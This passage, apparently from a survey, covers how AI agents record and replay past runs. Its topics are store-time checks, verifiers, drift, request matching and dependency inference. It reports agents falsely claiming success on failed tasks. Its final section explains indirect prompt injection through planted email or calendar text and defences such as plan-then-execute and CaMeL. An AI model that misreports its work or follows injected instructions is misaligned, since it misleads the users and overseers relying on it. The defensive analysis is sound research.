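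Skill at a task and the ability to adapt are partly separate. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original command-line tasks but trailed it by almost 13 points on the altered ones. Training can improve adaptation. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of a small model's practice tasks with altered ones, its success on new altered tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, while its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. If developers train larger models this way, the accuracy argument for replay will weaken, especially for tasks that vary, but the cost argument will remain.

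Stronger models should also make better recordings, partly because they have better runs to choose from. In the *Learn2Play* games, Claude Opus 5 with no memory averaged 36.6, but its best attempt in each series averaged 53.4, higher than its average with complete records. Half of the games never change and always respond to the same actions in the same way. In those, a system could let the agent explore, then replay its best attempt for the same score every time. This requires a reliable way to tell which attempt was best, which the games provide but most office tasks don't.

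Stronger models may also handle imperfect guidance better. On the household tasks in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, keeping written guidance instead of discarding it cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, but the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Each model wrote its own guidance, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger model wrote better guidance or was less misled by bad guidance. The DeltaReplay test, in which a smaller model used a larger one's recordings, is more direct evidence that a strong model's work can help a weaker one.

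Agents can also learn to check their work from a recording that includes a check. *Experience Rot* compares agents that had done the earlier task themselves with agents given a history written by the researchers, in which the previous agent made the call and then looked up the stored result. After a silent change, 46% of the first group and 88% of the second succeeded. The second group copied the outdated call too, but most of them also copied the check, saw that the result was wrong and corrected it. When the researchers left the check out of the history, the success rate fell to 58%.

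## Noticing that a recording is wrong or out of date

Most recordings contain no check of their own, so something else has to reveal that they are bad.

A recording can be bad in three ways. Suppose a system has recorded an agent booking Priya's meeting. The recording may never have worked, for example if the agent filled in the event and reported success without saving it. Drift, meaning later changes to the calendar app, may break a step, as when an update renames the "Create event" button and the replay can't find it. Drift may also leave every step working but change the result. If the calendar starts saving new events as drafts, the replay finishes but Priya never gets an invitation.

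Only the renamed button stops the replay. The unsaved event and the draft both look like success unless something examines the result.

### PreAct's two checks

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that tests the screen before each replayed action and tests each new recording before keeping it. The system works with agents that operate phones, desktops and websites through the screen. When the agent first completes a task, a language model compiles the trace into a small program made of states and transitions. Each state specifies what should be on the screen, and each transition holds an action, such as a tap, that leads to the next state. Values from the original request become parameters.

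When a new request arrives, PreAct goes through four steps:

1. It looks for a stored program that fits the request. If there is none, the agent does the task afresh.
2. It compares the screen with the program's current state, performs the next action only if they match, and repeats this until the program ends.
3. If a comparison or an action fails, the agent takes over from whatever is on the screen.
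4. If the agent succeeds, PreAct compiles its run into a new program and tests that program before storing it. The new program replaces any older one for the same kind of task.

A successful replay makes no model calls between steps. A state can have several transitions, so one program can handle a confirmation box that appears only in some versions of an app.

For the store-time check, PreAct resets the environment to its state before the task, runs the new program from the beginning and checks the result with the benchmark's own grader. It keeps the program only if the replay finishes without an error and the grader finds the task done. Without the reset, a program whose taps do nothing could pass the grader if the environment still held the result of earlier actions.

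### The contact that was never saved

Li prints the program that PreAct compiled from a request to add Emilia Gonzalez to a phone's contacts. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| State | What must be on the screen | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| contacts app open | the button for a new contact | tap the button |
| form open | the "First name" field | type the first name |
| first name entered | the "Last name" field | type the last name |
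| last name entered | the "Phone" field | type the number |
| number entered | the label "Mobile" | tap the label |
| phone type selected | the "Save" button | tap the button |
| contact saved | no requirement | stop |

After typing the first name, the program checks only that the last-name field is present. Both fields belong to the same form, so the test can pass while the first-name field is empty. Li's introduction describes a stricter test, which requires the name field to contain the typed value, but the printed program doesn't include it. The program's final state has no test.

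In Li's example, a stale field leaves the name blank, the program taps "Save" anyway, and the replay reports that it completed every step even though it added no contact. If PreAct stored that program, later requests to add a contact could fail the same way. The store-time check rejects the program because the grader finds no new contact.

A program with a better check would search the contact list for the new name after saving. That would test every replay, whereas the store-time check tests only one. This matters for programs that work only some of the time. In trials without the store-time check, a program for clearing Chrome's history succeeded in three of five repeats and ran to the end without completing the task in the other two. A program that succeeds 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing a single test, even with a perfect grader. Requiring two successful replays would cut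 that chance to 36%.

### What the store-time check achieved

Li tested PreAct on small parts of three benchmarks: AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena (a set of simulated websites). The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash for AndroidWorld and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the other two. Each trial began with an empty store. The agent went through all the tasks once, then again with whatever programs PreAct had kept. Li ran five trials with the store-time check and five without it on AndroidWorld and OSWorld, and four of each on WebArena. The table gives the average number of tasks solved on the first and second pass.

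| | Tasks | With the check | Without the check | Gap between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 11.0 → 9.6 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld | 6 | 5.0 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WebArena | 12 | 6.0 → 2.0 | 5.75 → 0 | 1.75 |

Without the check, PreAct replayed faulty programs, so the second pass was always worse on average. With the check, results improved or held steady on two of the three benchmarks. When Li paired the trials, the version with the check did better in 13 of 14 pairs and tied in the other. The samples are small, though. A one-sided sign test gives p = 0.031 for AndroidWorld and for OSWorld, and 0.125 for WebArena.

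The AndroidWorld figure of 2.6 tasks is probably too high, because the trials without the check happened to score higher on the first pass and so had more room to drop. On the second pass alone, the check improved the score by 1.4 tasks on AndroidWorld, 2.4 on OSWorld and 2.0 on WebArena.

Li takes the similar gains, 1.75 to 2.6 tasks, as a sign that compiling produces faulty programs at about the same rate on all three benchmarks. But the benchmarks differ in size, and the gains are 17, 43 and 15 percentage points as shares of the tasks, so the similar counts may be a coincidence.

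Li's headline speed-up of 8.5 to 13 times comes only from WebArena, where replay was least useful. Without the store-time check, all 48 replays there gave the wrong result. For AndroidWorld, Li says only that a task with a stored program finishes in seconds.

The check takes longer than the agent's own run. Its median time was 76 seconds on AndroidWorld, compared with 47 for the agent, and 141 seconds on OSWorld, compared with 65. By these medians, even if replaying took no time, it would take two repeats of a task on AndroidWorld and three on OSWorld to make up for the time the check takes, although Li writes that the first repeat is enough.

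### Muscle-Mem and the changes that made no difference

PreAct did poorly on WebArena even with the check because the tasks require finding information, such as the best-selling product of a certain year. Most of the compiled programs couldn't reproduce the answer, so the check rejected about 83% of them. PreAct then had nothing to replay, and at first it just stopped on the second pass. When Li made it call the agent instead, the average rose from 2.0 to 6.25 tasks.

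This matched Muscle-Mem, a record-and-replay tool that also averaged 6.25. Li describes Muscle-Mem as replaying actions without checking the screen and calling the agent when a step fails, which happened in 50% to 67% of cases. Four trials each are too few to establish that the two are equally good, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy came from letting the agent do the task again. PreAct's second pass with this fallback used about 65,000 tokens, more than the 50,000 used in the first pass.

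Several other features turned out not to matter. Hand-written safeguards, such as a double tap before typing, left the first pass unchanged at 10.2 AndroidWorld tasks and moved the second from 10.6 to 11.0, well within chance variation. PreAct's extra instructions for the agent can't explain its results, because the agent never received them. The rejection rate was about the same, at 89%, when Gemini compiled the WebArena programs instead of Claude. A simple text-similarity search chose among stored programs at least as well as a language model did.

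The screen checks before each action had no clear effect either. Li compared versions with and without them in three matched pairs of AndroidWorld trials. The version with the checks solved one more task in two pairs and the same number in the third. Li attributes this to how little goes wrong during such short tasks. The apps also stayed the same between the two passes, so the experiment hardly tested the case where the checks should help most.

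The version of AgentRR that Liu and colleagues built into MobiMem checks each step and updates what it has stored, although Li writes that AgentRR does neither. The original proposal by Feng and colleagues already includes check functions. PreAct's new contribution is an independent test of a whole program's result before it stores the program.

### How many bad recordings get through

A little algebra shows what a store-time check is worth. Suppose a new recording is good with probability p, and the check catches a share c of the bad ones and passes all the good ones. Of all new recordings, a share p are good and enter the store, and a share (1 − p)(1 − c) are bad and enter anyway. So

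share of stored recordings that are bad = (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.9, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. Without the check it would be 5%.

The answer depends heavily on p. If only 60% of a weaker agent's recordings were good, the same check would leave about 6% of the stored recordings bad. And p can be much lower than the agent's success rate, because compiling a successful run can produce a faulty program. If the 83% of WebArena programs that PreAct's check rejected were in fact bad, p was about 0.17 there. A check that caught nine in ten bad programs would then leave about a third of the stored programs bad.

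Real checks also reject some good recordings. If a check rejects a share d of them, the first term in the denominator becomes p(1 − d). For a strong agent, this hardly changes the quality of the store, but it leads to more fresh runs, which reduces the saving.

### Checking without a benchmark's grader

The main objection to PreAct's store-time check is that it needs a grader that knows the correct result and a way to reset the environment, which the benchmarks provide but live systems seldom have. Nobody writes a grader for every task, and rerunning "send the email" to test it sends a second email. Li acknowledges the problem of repeated side effects and suggests a read-only check of the result, a trial in a sandbox or a way to undo the actions.

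*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a read-only check of this kind. After an agent finishes, a model inspects the app, lists what the request requires and looks for evidence in the screen, files and databases. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count as evidence. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, VeriCUA gives no verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which works only from the record of a run. The verifier writes criteria for the task and selects the most relevant screenshots for each one.

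The table shows how often these checkers and two simpler ones were wrong. The simpler ones are a single model call and an older GPT-4o judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. VeriCUA's undecided cases count as rejections. The last column applies the formula with p = 0.95.

| Checker and test set | Bad runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Share of the store that would be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, AndroidWorld | 7.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
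| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 13.9% | 28.7% | 1.0% |
| Single model call, OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 web runs | 1% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 other web runs | 8% | 31% | 0.6% |
| WebVoyager judge, the same 106 runs | 60% | 12% | 3.5% |

The better checkers keep the store almost as clean as the hypothetical check with c = 0.9, but most discard nearly a third of the good recordings. A stronger model doesn't remove this trade-off by itself. When Rosset and colleagues switched the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of bad runs it accepted in the set of 140 fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of good runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

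These error rates may be lower than the checkers would have in practice. A system would normally try to store only runs that the agent reports as completed, and those are harder to judge than obvious failures. Sun and colleagues report that VeriCUA rejects about 80% of false claims of success. At c = 0.8, about 1% of the store would be bad. VeriCUA could also read everything on the test phone that the benchmark's grader could, which an ordinary app wouldn't allow. When it had only the screen, it reached fewer verdicts but didn't accept more bad runs.

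People don't always agree on whether a run succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 931 phone runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Pairs of annotators initially agreed 88.4% of the time, and the best model judge matched the final verdict in 90.9% of cases.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a 2026 paper, found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs in some customer-service tasks, but in only 3% of failed runs in telecom support. The language models it used as judges were poor at spotting these claims. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge for the same amount of human review, though they need tuning to each kind of task.

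Confirming that a run succeeded doesn't show that the recording made from it is correct. VeriCUA might correctly confirm that the agent saved Emilia's details, but the program compiled from that run could still leave out a step. A live system could handle this by treating a new program as unproven until it has checked the result the next time the user wants a contact added. This test would cause no extra side effects, but the user would bear the risk of the first replay.

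An agent can also reach a correct result by a bad procedure. Suppose it books Priya's meeting for 14:00 without looking at the calendar, and the hour happens to be free. Any check of the result will pass, and next week's replay will book 14:00 again. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measures how common such successes are. Counting only successes that followed a sound procedure lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% on retail tasks and from 60% to 44% on airline tasks. A bad procedure matters more in a recording than in a single run, because the system reuses the procedure.

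### When a good recording goes stale

A recording that passes a check when it is stored can still stop working later. Suppose each good recording has a 1% chance per week of going bad because something changed. After a year, 0.99⁵², or about 59%, of the good recordings would still work. A store that started with 0.5% bad recordings would end the year with about 41%.

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) sorts such changes by the stage of reuse they affect. A contextual shift changes the site's layout or workflow, so a stored skill may no longer fit where the agent uses it. A perceptual shift changes the details that software uses to recognise a button or field. An execution shift adds an obstacle, such as a pop-up that blocks the next click.

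Software testers have long dealt with perceptual shifts. Test scripts find a button through a locator, such as its identifier in the page's code. *ReproBreak* (Adamietz and Noller, 2026) defines a locator break as a change after which the old locator no longer identifies the intended element. A missing element stops the script, which makes the problem visible. But recordings that store the position of a click break silently when the layout changes, with no sign of which step needs repair (*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, 2026).

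Chen and colleagues tested agents with learned skills on 355 tasks in three web systems. Skill calls failed 9.8% of the time on sites without added disturbances, 16.7% after perceptual shifts and 27.6% when pop-ups got in the way. Overall success in the same three conditions was 41.0%, 35.2% and 18.7%. Stale skills can't explain all of that drop, since one of the methods used a stored skill only about once every six tasks. The agents evidently had trouble with the altered sites themselves.

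A test with real updates separates the two effects better. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) had agents build up experience on version 15 of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then attempt the same 180 tasks on version 18.9. Each system also attempted the tasks on the new version without the old experience.

| | No earlier experience | Experience from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
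| AWM, which stores workflows as text | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank, which stores lessons | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

All three systems did better on the newer version than on version 15 when they started without old experience, so the newer version wasn't harder in itself. The old experience hurt their performance, apparently because it referred to buttons and page positions that had changed. SKILL.nb stores code for some steps with a written description, and runs tests before and after each step. If the code no longer passes, the agent follows the description instead.

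These step tests don't use the benchmark's grader, so a live system could run them too. On 258 difficult web tasks, removing the tests cut SKILL.nb's success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%. It also raised the rate at which updates to stored workflows broke something that had worked, from 3.3% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence for step-by-step checks than PreAct's three pairs of trials, although SKILL.nb also uses its tests to decide which updates to keep.

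Checks during a replay find drift only once the user is waiting for the result. A system could look for drift in advance, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that few systems did. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced SkillGuard, a tool that extracts a skill's assumptions about outside services and software and tests whether they still hold. It ignores values that the skill mentions but doesn't depend on. Simpler probes that didn't make this distinction produced 40% false positives, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the best model, it caught 76% of known harmful changes.

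If a tool caught 76% of the changes in the one-year example and the system removed the affected recordings, about 14% of the remaining recordings would be bad instead of 41%. The tool would still depend on the skill's description of the outside world. If that description doesn't include the fact that the calendar sends invitations immediately, a switch to saving them as drafts won't contradict it, and the problem may go unnoticed until Priya asks where her invitation is.

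## Whether a recording fits a new request

A correct, up-to-date recording can still be the wrong one for a new request. Suppose a system has such a recording of an agent booking an hour with Priya to discuss the budget, and then receives four new requests.

| New request | How much of the recording applies |
|---|---|
| "Find an hour with Omar to go over hiring" | every step, with a new name and topic |
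| "Get Priya and me together about the budget" | every step, although the wording differs |
| "Find an hour with Priya, who's in Singapore this week" | most steps, but none of them converts time zones |
| "Cancel the hour with Priya about the budget" | almost nothing, although the words are similar |

The system has to choose a suitable recording and then work out which parts of it should change. It might choose the wrong recording and book a second meeting when the user wants to cancel the first, or choose the right one but send Priya an invitation meant for Omar. A single past run is limited evidence for both decisions, because it shows only one set of words, values and steps that worked.

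### Matching requests by keyword

Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, describe a store of past plans for agents in which one model plans and another carries out the steps. It works as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reduces the request to a keyword that describes its general aim.
2. Software looks for exactly that keyword in the store.
3. If the keyword is there (a hit), a small model adapts the stored plan to the new request.
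4. If it isn't (a miss), a large model plans the task afresh. After a successful run, software strips the lengthy reasoning from the log, a small model removes names and numbers, and the system stores the resulting template under the keyword.

In one example, a user asks for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019, which is its current assets divided by its current liabilities. A large model has a second model find both totals in Costco's accounts, then divides them to get 1.01. The system stores this plan under "working capital ratio". When a user later asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021, a small model fills in the plan with the new company and year and gets 1.19.

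Across all the paper's benchmarks, the method cut costs by an average of 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of using the large model to plan every time. The table shows the results for 200 questions from FinanceBench, which tests reasoning about company accounts. The large planner was GPT-4o and the small one was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Planning method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model every time | 91.0% | $4.03 |
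| Stored templates | 85.5% | $1.86 |
| Full logs of past runs as examples | 72.0% | $1.99 |
| Small model every time | 54.0% | $0.21 |

The small model did better with a short template than with a full log, whose length and irrelevant detail made it hard to use.

Zhang and colleagues report that answers were about as accurate after a hit as after a miss. Reuse could still reduce accuracy, because questions that recur may be easier. The system found a template for 46% of the questions. If the large model was 91% accurate on the rest, accuracy on the hits must have been about 79%. Another of their tests also suggests that reuse reduces accuracy. When the system had room for only one template, it had hits on 2% of questions and was 92% accurate.

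### Requests that look alike

A more common way to match requests is to compare their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that matching by keywords gave fewer false matches and fewer missed ones than comparing embeddings, at every similarity threshold they tried. They think that embeddings of whole requests give too much weight to details such as company names.

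Embeddings can also give details too little weight. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that stores answers to questions about industrial equipment. When asked for the "tonnage" readings of two chillers in the first week of December 2020, the system returned a stored answer about a different measurement from one chiller in June. A second model, meant to catch bad matches, had scored this one at 0.97, above the 0.92 needed to pass.

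In a test of 80 requests, the system reused an answer 36 times, nine of them wrongly, and missed 21 of the 48 requests it could have answered from the store. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more correct ones. A store of actions can allow looser matches, because the chiller's number can be a parameter, but the verb has to be right. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.91 between "check email" and "send email", but only about 0.65 between "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" Any threshold low enough to match the two NVDA requests would also match "check email" with "send email".

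Keyword matching works poorly on short requests too. Basu's version of the keyword method scored between 0% and 12% on personal requests, which are often three to eight words long. Basu wrote that version for the comparison, so the original might do better. Keywords also rarely matched on GAIA, a benchmark of varied research tasks, but Zhang and colleagues still cut costs there by 76%, partly by reusing plans when the agent had to replan during a task.

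Basu instead files each request under an action and its target, and stores the other details separately. "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" then share a recording, while a request to send email uses a different one. A small classifier trained on eight examples per category chose the right category for 91.1% of requests when there were eight categories. On a harder set with 20 categories, it was right for only 55.3%.

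### Why a false match costs more than a miss

After a miss, the agent reasons afresh, which costs no more than having no recordings at all. After a false match, it may carry out the wrong procedure. Suppose that reusing a recording saves s when the match is right and costs h when it is wrong, and that a match is right with probability q. Reuse pays on average when

q > h / (s + h)

The song-removal workflow described earlier saved about $0.004 per run. If removing the wrong songs does $1 worth of harm, a match has to be right more than 99.6% of the time for the savings to outweigh the harm.

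The classifier can leave a request unmatched when its confidence is low. Basu found a setting at which it matched 88.0% of requests in the easier set, and about 95.4% of those matches were correct. By the formula, that is worthwhile only if the harm from a false match is less than about 20 times the benefit of a correct one. In the harder set, the classifier made no mistakes only when it matched just nine of 280 requests.

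Nine correct matches are too few to show that a setting is safe. Basu gives three formulas for choosing a setting from labelled examples. The tightest formula requires about 1,000 examples to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that at most 1% of requests get a false match, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on those examples.

Looser matching also hurt accuracy on FinanceBench. When Zhang and colleagues accepted keywords that were more than 60% similar, instead of only identical ones, hits rose from 46% to 64% and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.0%. On 200 questions, looser matching produced 36 more hits and 17 fewer correct answers, and saved $0.93.

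In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) tested how a recording is chosen separately from how much it helps. They had GPT-5-mini look up economic figures on official websites, and turned 50 successful runs into written procedures with parameters. When they gave the agent the right procedure for a new version of a task, its success rate rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. They then tested several ways of supplying procedures from the whole library.

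| What the agent received | 150 tasks with a matching procedure | 210 tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 44.0% | 16.7% |
| Five found by search | 48.0% | 14.3% |
| One, marked as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% |
| All 50 | 18.0% | 6.7% |

In the third row, the agent got the correct procedure if one existed and the closest one available otherwise. The two-point gain on matching tasks could easily be due to chance, but the five-point loss on the others probably isn't (p = 0.043). Telling the agent that it could ignore the procedure did not prevent the loss. In some runs, a roughly relevant procedure kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress.

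A search for the closest procedure always returns something, so a system also needs a way to reject a poor match. *TraceCompiler* sends a request to a compiled workflow only if the two are highly similar, and otherwise sends it to an ordinary agent. El Yadouni and Li, who developed it, did not measure how often this choice is right. A wrong choice could matter, because the one workflow they ran ends by asking someone for money.

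### Finding the parts that vary

Reusing a recording of a matching task without updating the details that differ can be worse than using no recording. Quan and Liu also gave their agent the raw trace of a matching task, with only the final answer removed. The agent succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 41.0% without any help, and typically stopped early. The trace mixed the route through the website with details of the old question. It was also much longer than a written procedure, so those details may not explain the whole drop. Similarly, FlashScript's programs failed on new versions of the task when they were created from a run alone.

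Comparing several runs can show what varies. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCache, which groups similar requests and has a model write a program that reproduces the responses. The model can infer from "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon" and "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon" that only the item changes. GenCache runs the program on a new request only if the wording follows the same pattern. A cache that relied on similarity alone might treat the battery and cable requests as equivalent and order batteries twice.

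GenCache could handle 83% of requests in a shopping benchmark this way. But like the compiled workflows, its programs may treat a detail, such as the shop, as fixed if it never varied in the examples. Chakraborty and colleagues intend GenCache for actions that the user can reverse, such as adding an item to a cart.

### Why order does not prove dependency

Some values in a recording come from earlier steps rather than the request, and the order of the steps doesn't reliably indicate which step supplied them. In this invented trace, an agent arranges a room for a meeting with Priya.

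| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_contact: name "Priya Nair" | priya@example.com |
| 2 | find_room: date "5 March", people 2 | room R12 |
| 3 | book_room: room "R12", date "5 March" | booked |
| 4 | send_email: to "priya@example.com", text "See you in R12" | sent |

Step 2 uses nothing from step 1, so the two could run in either order. Step 4 uses the address from step 1. A program that assumed each step depends on the one before it would wrongly link step 2 to step 1 and miss the link between step 4 and step 1.

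*TraceCompiler* accepts a dependency between two calls only if the later call uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one. It must rule out the user's request, fixed settings, the tool's defaults and every other earlier call as sources. If the user had included Priya's address in the request, step 1 would no longer be the only possible source, so the system would mark the dependency as "suspected". That label alerts reviewers to the dependency but doesn't constrain the order of the steps. For each dependency it accepts, the system saves the value, the presumed source and the alternatives it ruled out, so that a person can check the reasoning.

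The rule considers only whether a step uses values returned by an earlier one, so it can miss an order that matters for another reason. Step 4 uses nothing that step 3 returned, so by this rule alone the email could go out before the booking, and Priya might hear about a room that someone else then takes.

### How well the dependency rule works

El Yadouni and Li tested the idea on 3,350 computer-generated conversations about travel, which contain 15,775 known dependencies. Precision (P) is the share of reported dependencies that are real, and recall (R) is the share of real dependencies that the method finds. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

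| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume each call depends on the one before | 0.584 | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| Choose the most recent possible source | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| Accept only if there is one possible source | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.133 |

El Yadouni and Li's main result, in the middle row, comes from a simple program, not the full system. The program rules out calls that could not have produced a value, which leaves 8.2 candidates on average, and picks the most recent. When it picked at random from the same candidates, precision fell to 0.403. They acknowledge that the precision comes mostly from picking the most recent call, not from ruling out alternatives, which their rule emphasises.

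The bottom row is closer to the rule as they state it, but it finds only 7% of the dependencies. They regard this as a lower bound, because the program can't detect, for instance, that a list of flights is the wrong type of value for a hotel booking. The task was also easier than it sounds because the data marked every value that came from an earlier call, so the program only had to find the source. The method in the top row didn't use these marks.

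In the full system, a language model applies the rule by following written instructions. It identified 248 of 250 dependencies correctly, but this result comes from a single run, and El Yadouni and Li neither recorded the model's version nor released its individual answers. A further test in AppWorld gave a precision of 0.993, which they treat only as a consistency check because they built the answer key on the same assumption about login tokens that the rule uses. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), which also reconstructs dependencies from agents' logs, notes that the field has no benchmarks with known correct answers for this task, so better tests may take time.

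### Calls that seem unnecessary

Traces also contain many calls that a replay might not need. El Yadouni and Li classified a median of 51.4% of calls as removable across 56 recurring AppWorld tasks. They counted only searches of the tools' documentation and exact repeats of earlier calls, so the true share could be higher.

It could also be lower, because some of these calls are useful. An agent may repeat a call to confirm that a change took effect, and the count includes that check as waste. Reading the documentation can also show an agent that a service has renamed a field. El Yadouni and Li warn that once a workflow omits these searches, a change that an agent would have adapted to can cause silent errors.

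### The branch that nobody recorded

The main example is a request for money through the payment app Venmo. Three recorded runs made 34 calls in total, and the compiled workflow needs 11 for the same three requests if the user is already logged in. About half of the original calls were documentation searches. One run also retried a login, and another went through three pages of a friend list. The workflow keeps this paging as a loop.

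Two of the three runs found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and the third used the phone's contacts. The traces don't show when to use each source, so *TraceCompiler* leaves this choice to a model.

To test the workflow on requests it hadn't seen, El Yadouni and Li held out each run in turn. The workflow could look up recipients only in the ways that the other two runs had. It passed 15 of 21 checks on the final state of the apps: all seven in two cases and one in the third. In the third case, the recipient wasn't a Venmo friend, and both of the other runs had looked up recipients in the friend list. The workflow stopped without requesting money from anyone.

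Stopping was the right response to a request that needed a branch neither trace contained. But a branch that appears in the traces may be unnecessary. El Yadouni and Li claimed that the task required both ways of finding a recipient. They withdrew the claim after running each one separately and finding that the phone's contacts worked for all three requests. The traces couldn't have shown this because they recorded only the path each agent took.

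The first correction wrongly reported that the friend list worked for only one request, when it worked for two. The test program had left out the search term and the page number, so it looked only at the first page of friends. Running the alternatives can answer a question that can't be settled from traces, but only if the test runs them properly.

The score of 15 out of 21 also depends on code that El Yadouni and Li wrote by hand. They translated the workflow into calls and replaced its one model decision with rules for reading these particular requests. If a request were worded differently, the rules would misread it instead of reporting an error. The score therefore shows that a compiled workflow can handle an unseen request, but not how often.

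The evidence for the step that groups traces by task is weaker. The paper reports 50 groups with a purity of 0.930, meaning 93% of the conversations belonged to their group's main category. When El Yadouni and Li repeated the process on the data they released, the closest result was 12 groups with a purity of 0.548. They no longer have the version of the data that produced the original figures.

One way to choose between branches is to store the circumstances in which each one occurred. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) does this for simulated robots. For each pair of consecutive plans, it records the range of conditions in which the pair appeared, such as how many objects the robot was holding, and reuses the second plan only within that range. A simpler version that followed the usual next plan regardless of the surroundings did worse than asking GPT-5 each time. For the Venmo task,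 the useful condition would be whether the recipient is on the friend list. But with only three traces, many irrelevant conditions could appear to explain the choice equally well.

### Procedures that carry over and decisions that do not

A recorded choice may not suit the next request, even if a user approved it. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) took tasks that agents had failed and then completed after feedback. They gave an agent with a related task the record of either the failed attempt or the whole corrected run. The table shows the share of 100 new tasks that agents completed in each of two settings.

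| Record supplied | Insurance and consulting workflows | Banking, law and consulting projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 47% |
| Failed attempt | 23% | 45% |
| Corrected run | 67% | 45% |

The workflows have rules that apply to every customer, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards. When agents received a written procedure drawn from the corrected run instead of the failed one, violations of the ticket rule fell from 40 to seven. In one case, the new customer's eligibility differed from the earlier customer's, so repeating the earlier decision would have been wrong. The agent correctly rejected the application with or without the corrected procedure, but it handled the ticket properly only with it.

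The projects depend more on choices that belong to one client or one spreadsheet. In one project, the user asked for a valuation with mid-year discounting, which treats each year's income as arriving halfway through the year. The procedure from the corrected run described a full-year method as approved by the user. The agent calculated the valuation both ways but submitted the full-year figures. Agents passed this task when they had no record or a record of the failed attempt, but failed with any version of the corrected record. Zhang and Lin selected this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

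## Whether fixed actions are safer actions

A payment to the wrong account, or a list of job cuts sent to the whole team, is harder to put right than a valuation done by the wrong method, which the client can ask to have redone. So a developer also has to ask whether an agent that follows a recording does less harm than one that decides every step. An action is unsafe if the user didn't authorise it and it could do damage, whether it resulted from the model's own mistake or from someone deliberately misleading the agent.

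### What a fixed sequence rules out

When software replays the recorded calls, a step that isn't in the recording can't happen. An agent can't invent a deletion, for example, unless the recording already contains one. Replay also stops an agent from skipping a safeguard, but only if the recorded run included it. In Khatchadourian's case of the trade with a negative price, all three runs quarantined the trade but only one alerted a human. Replaying that run would alert someone every time, while replaying either of the others never would.

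A fixed sequence also limits what hostile text can do. Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and a language model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone puts instructions in that material, hoping an agent will follow them. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the inbox. An agent that chooses its actions as it goes might follow it, but a replay runs only the recorded steps, so the email can't add a forwarding step.

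Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of their six designs is plan-then-execute. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the agent commits to two calls before it opens the calendar, first to read today's entries and then to email John. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient.

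A recording resembles such a plan, but it comes from a run in which the model was already reading emails and web pages, while the planner works only from the user's request. Hostile text may have influenced the recorded steps. If it did, replay repeats the effects of that injection, even though it protects later runs from new ones.

### What fixed plans achieve and what they cost

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program. One model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes Python code that determines which calls to make. This model never receives the results of those calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts or summarises information from the results. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a call that breaks a policy, such as one that would send private data to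 someone not authorised to read it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. They ran each model on 949 tasks with a planted injection. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

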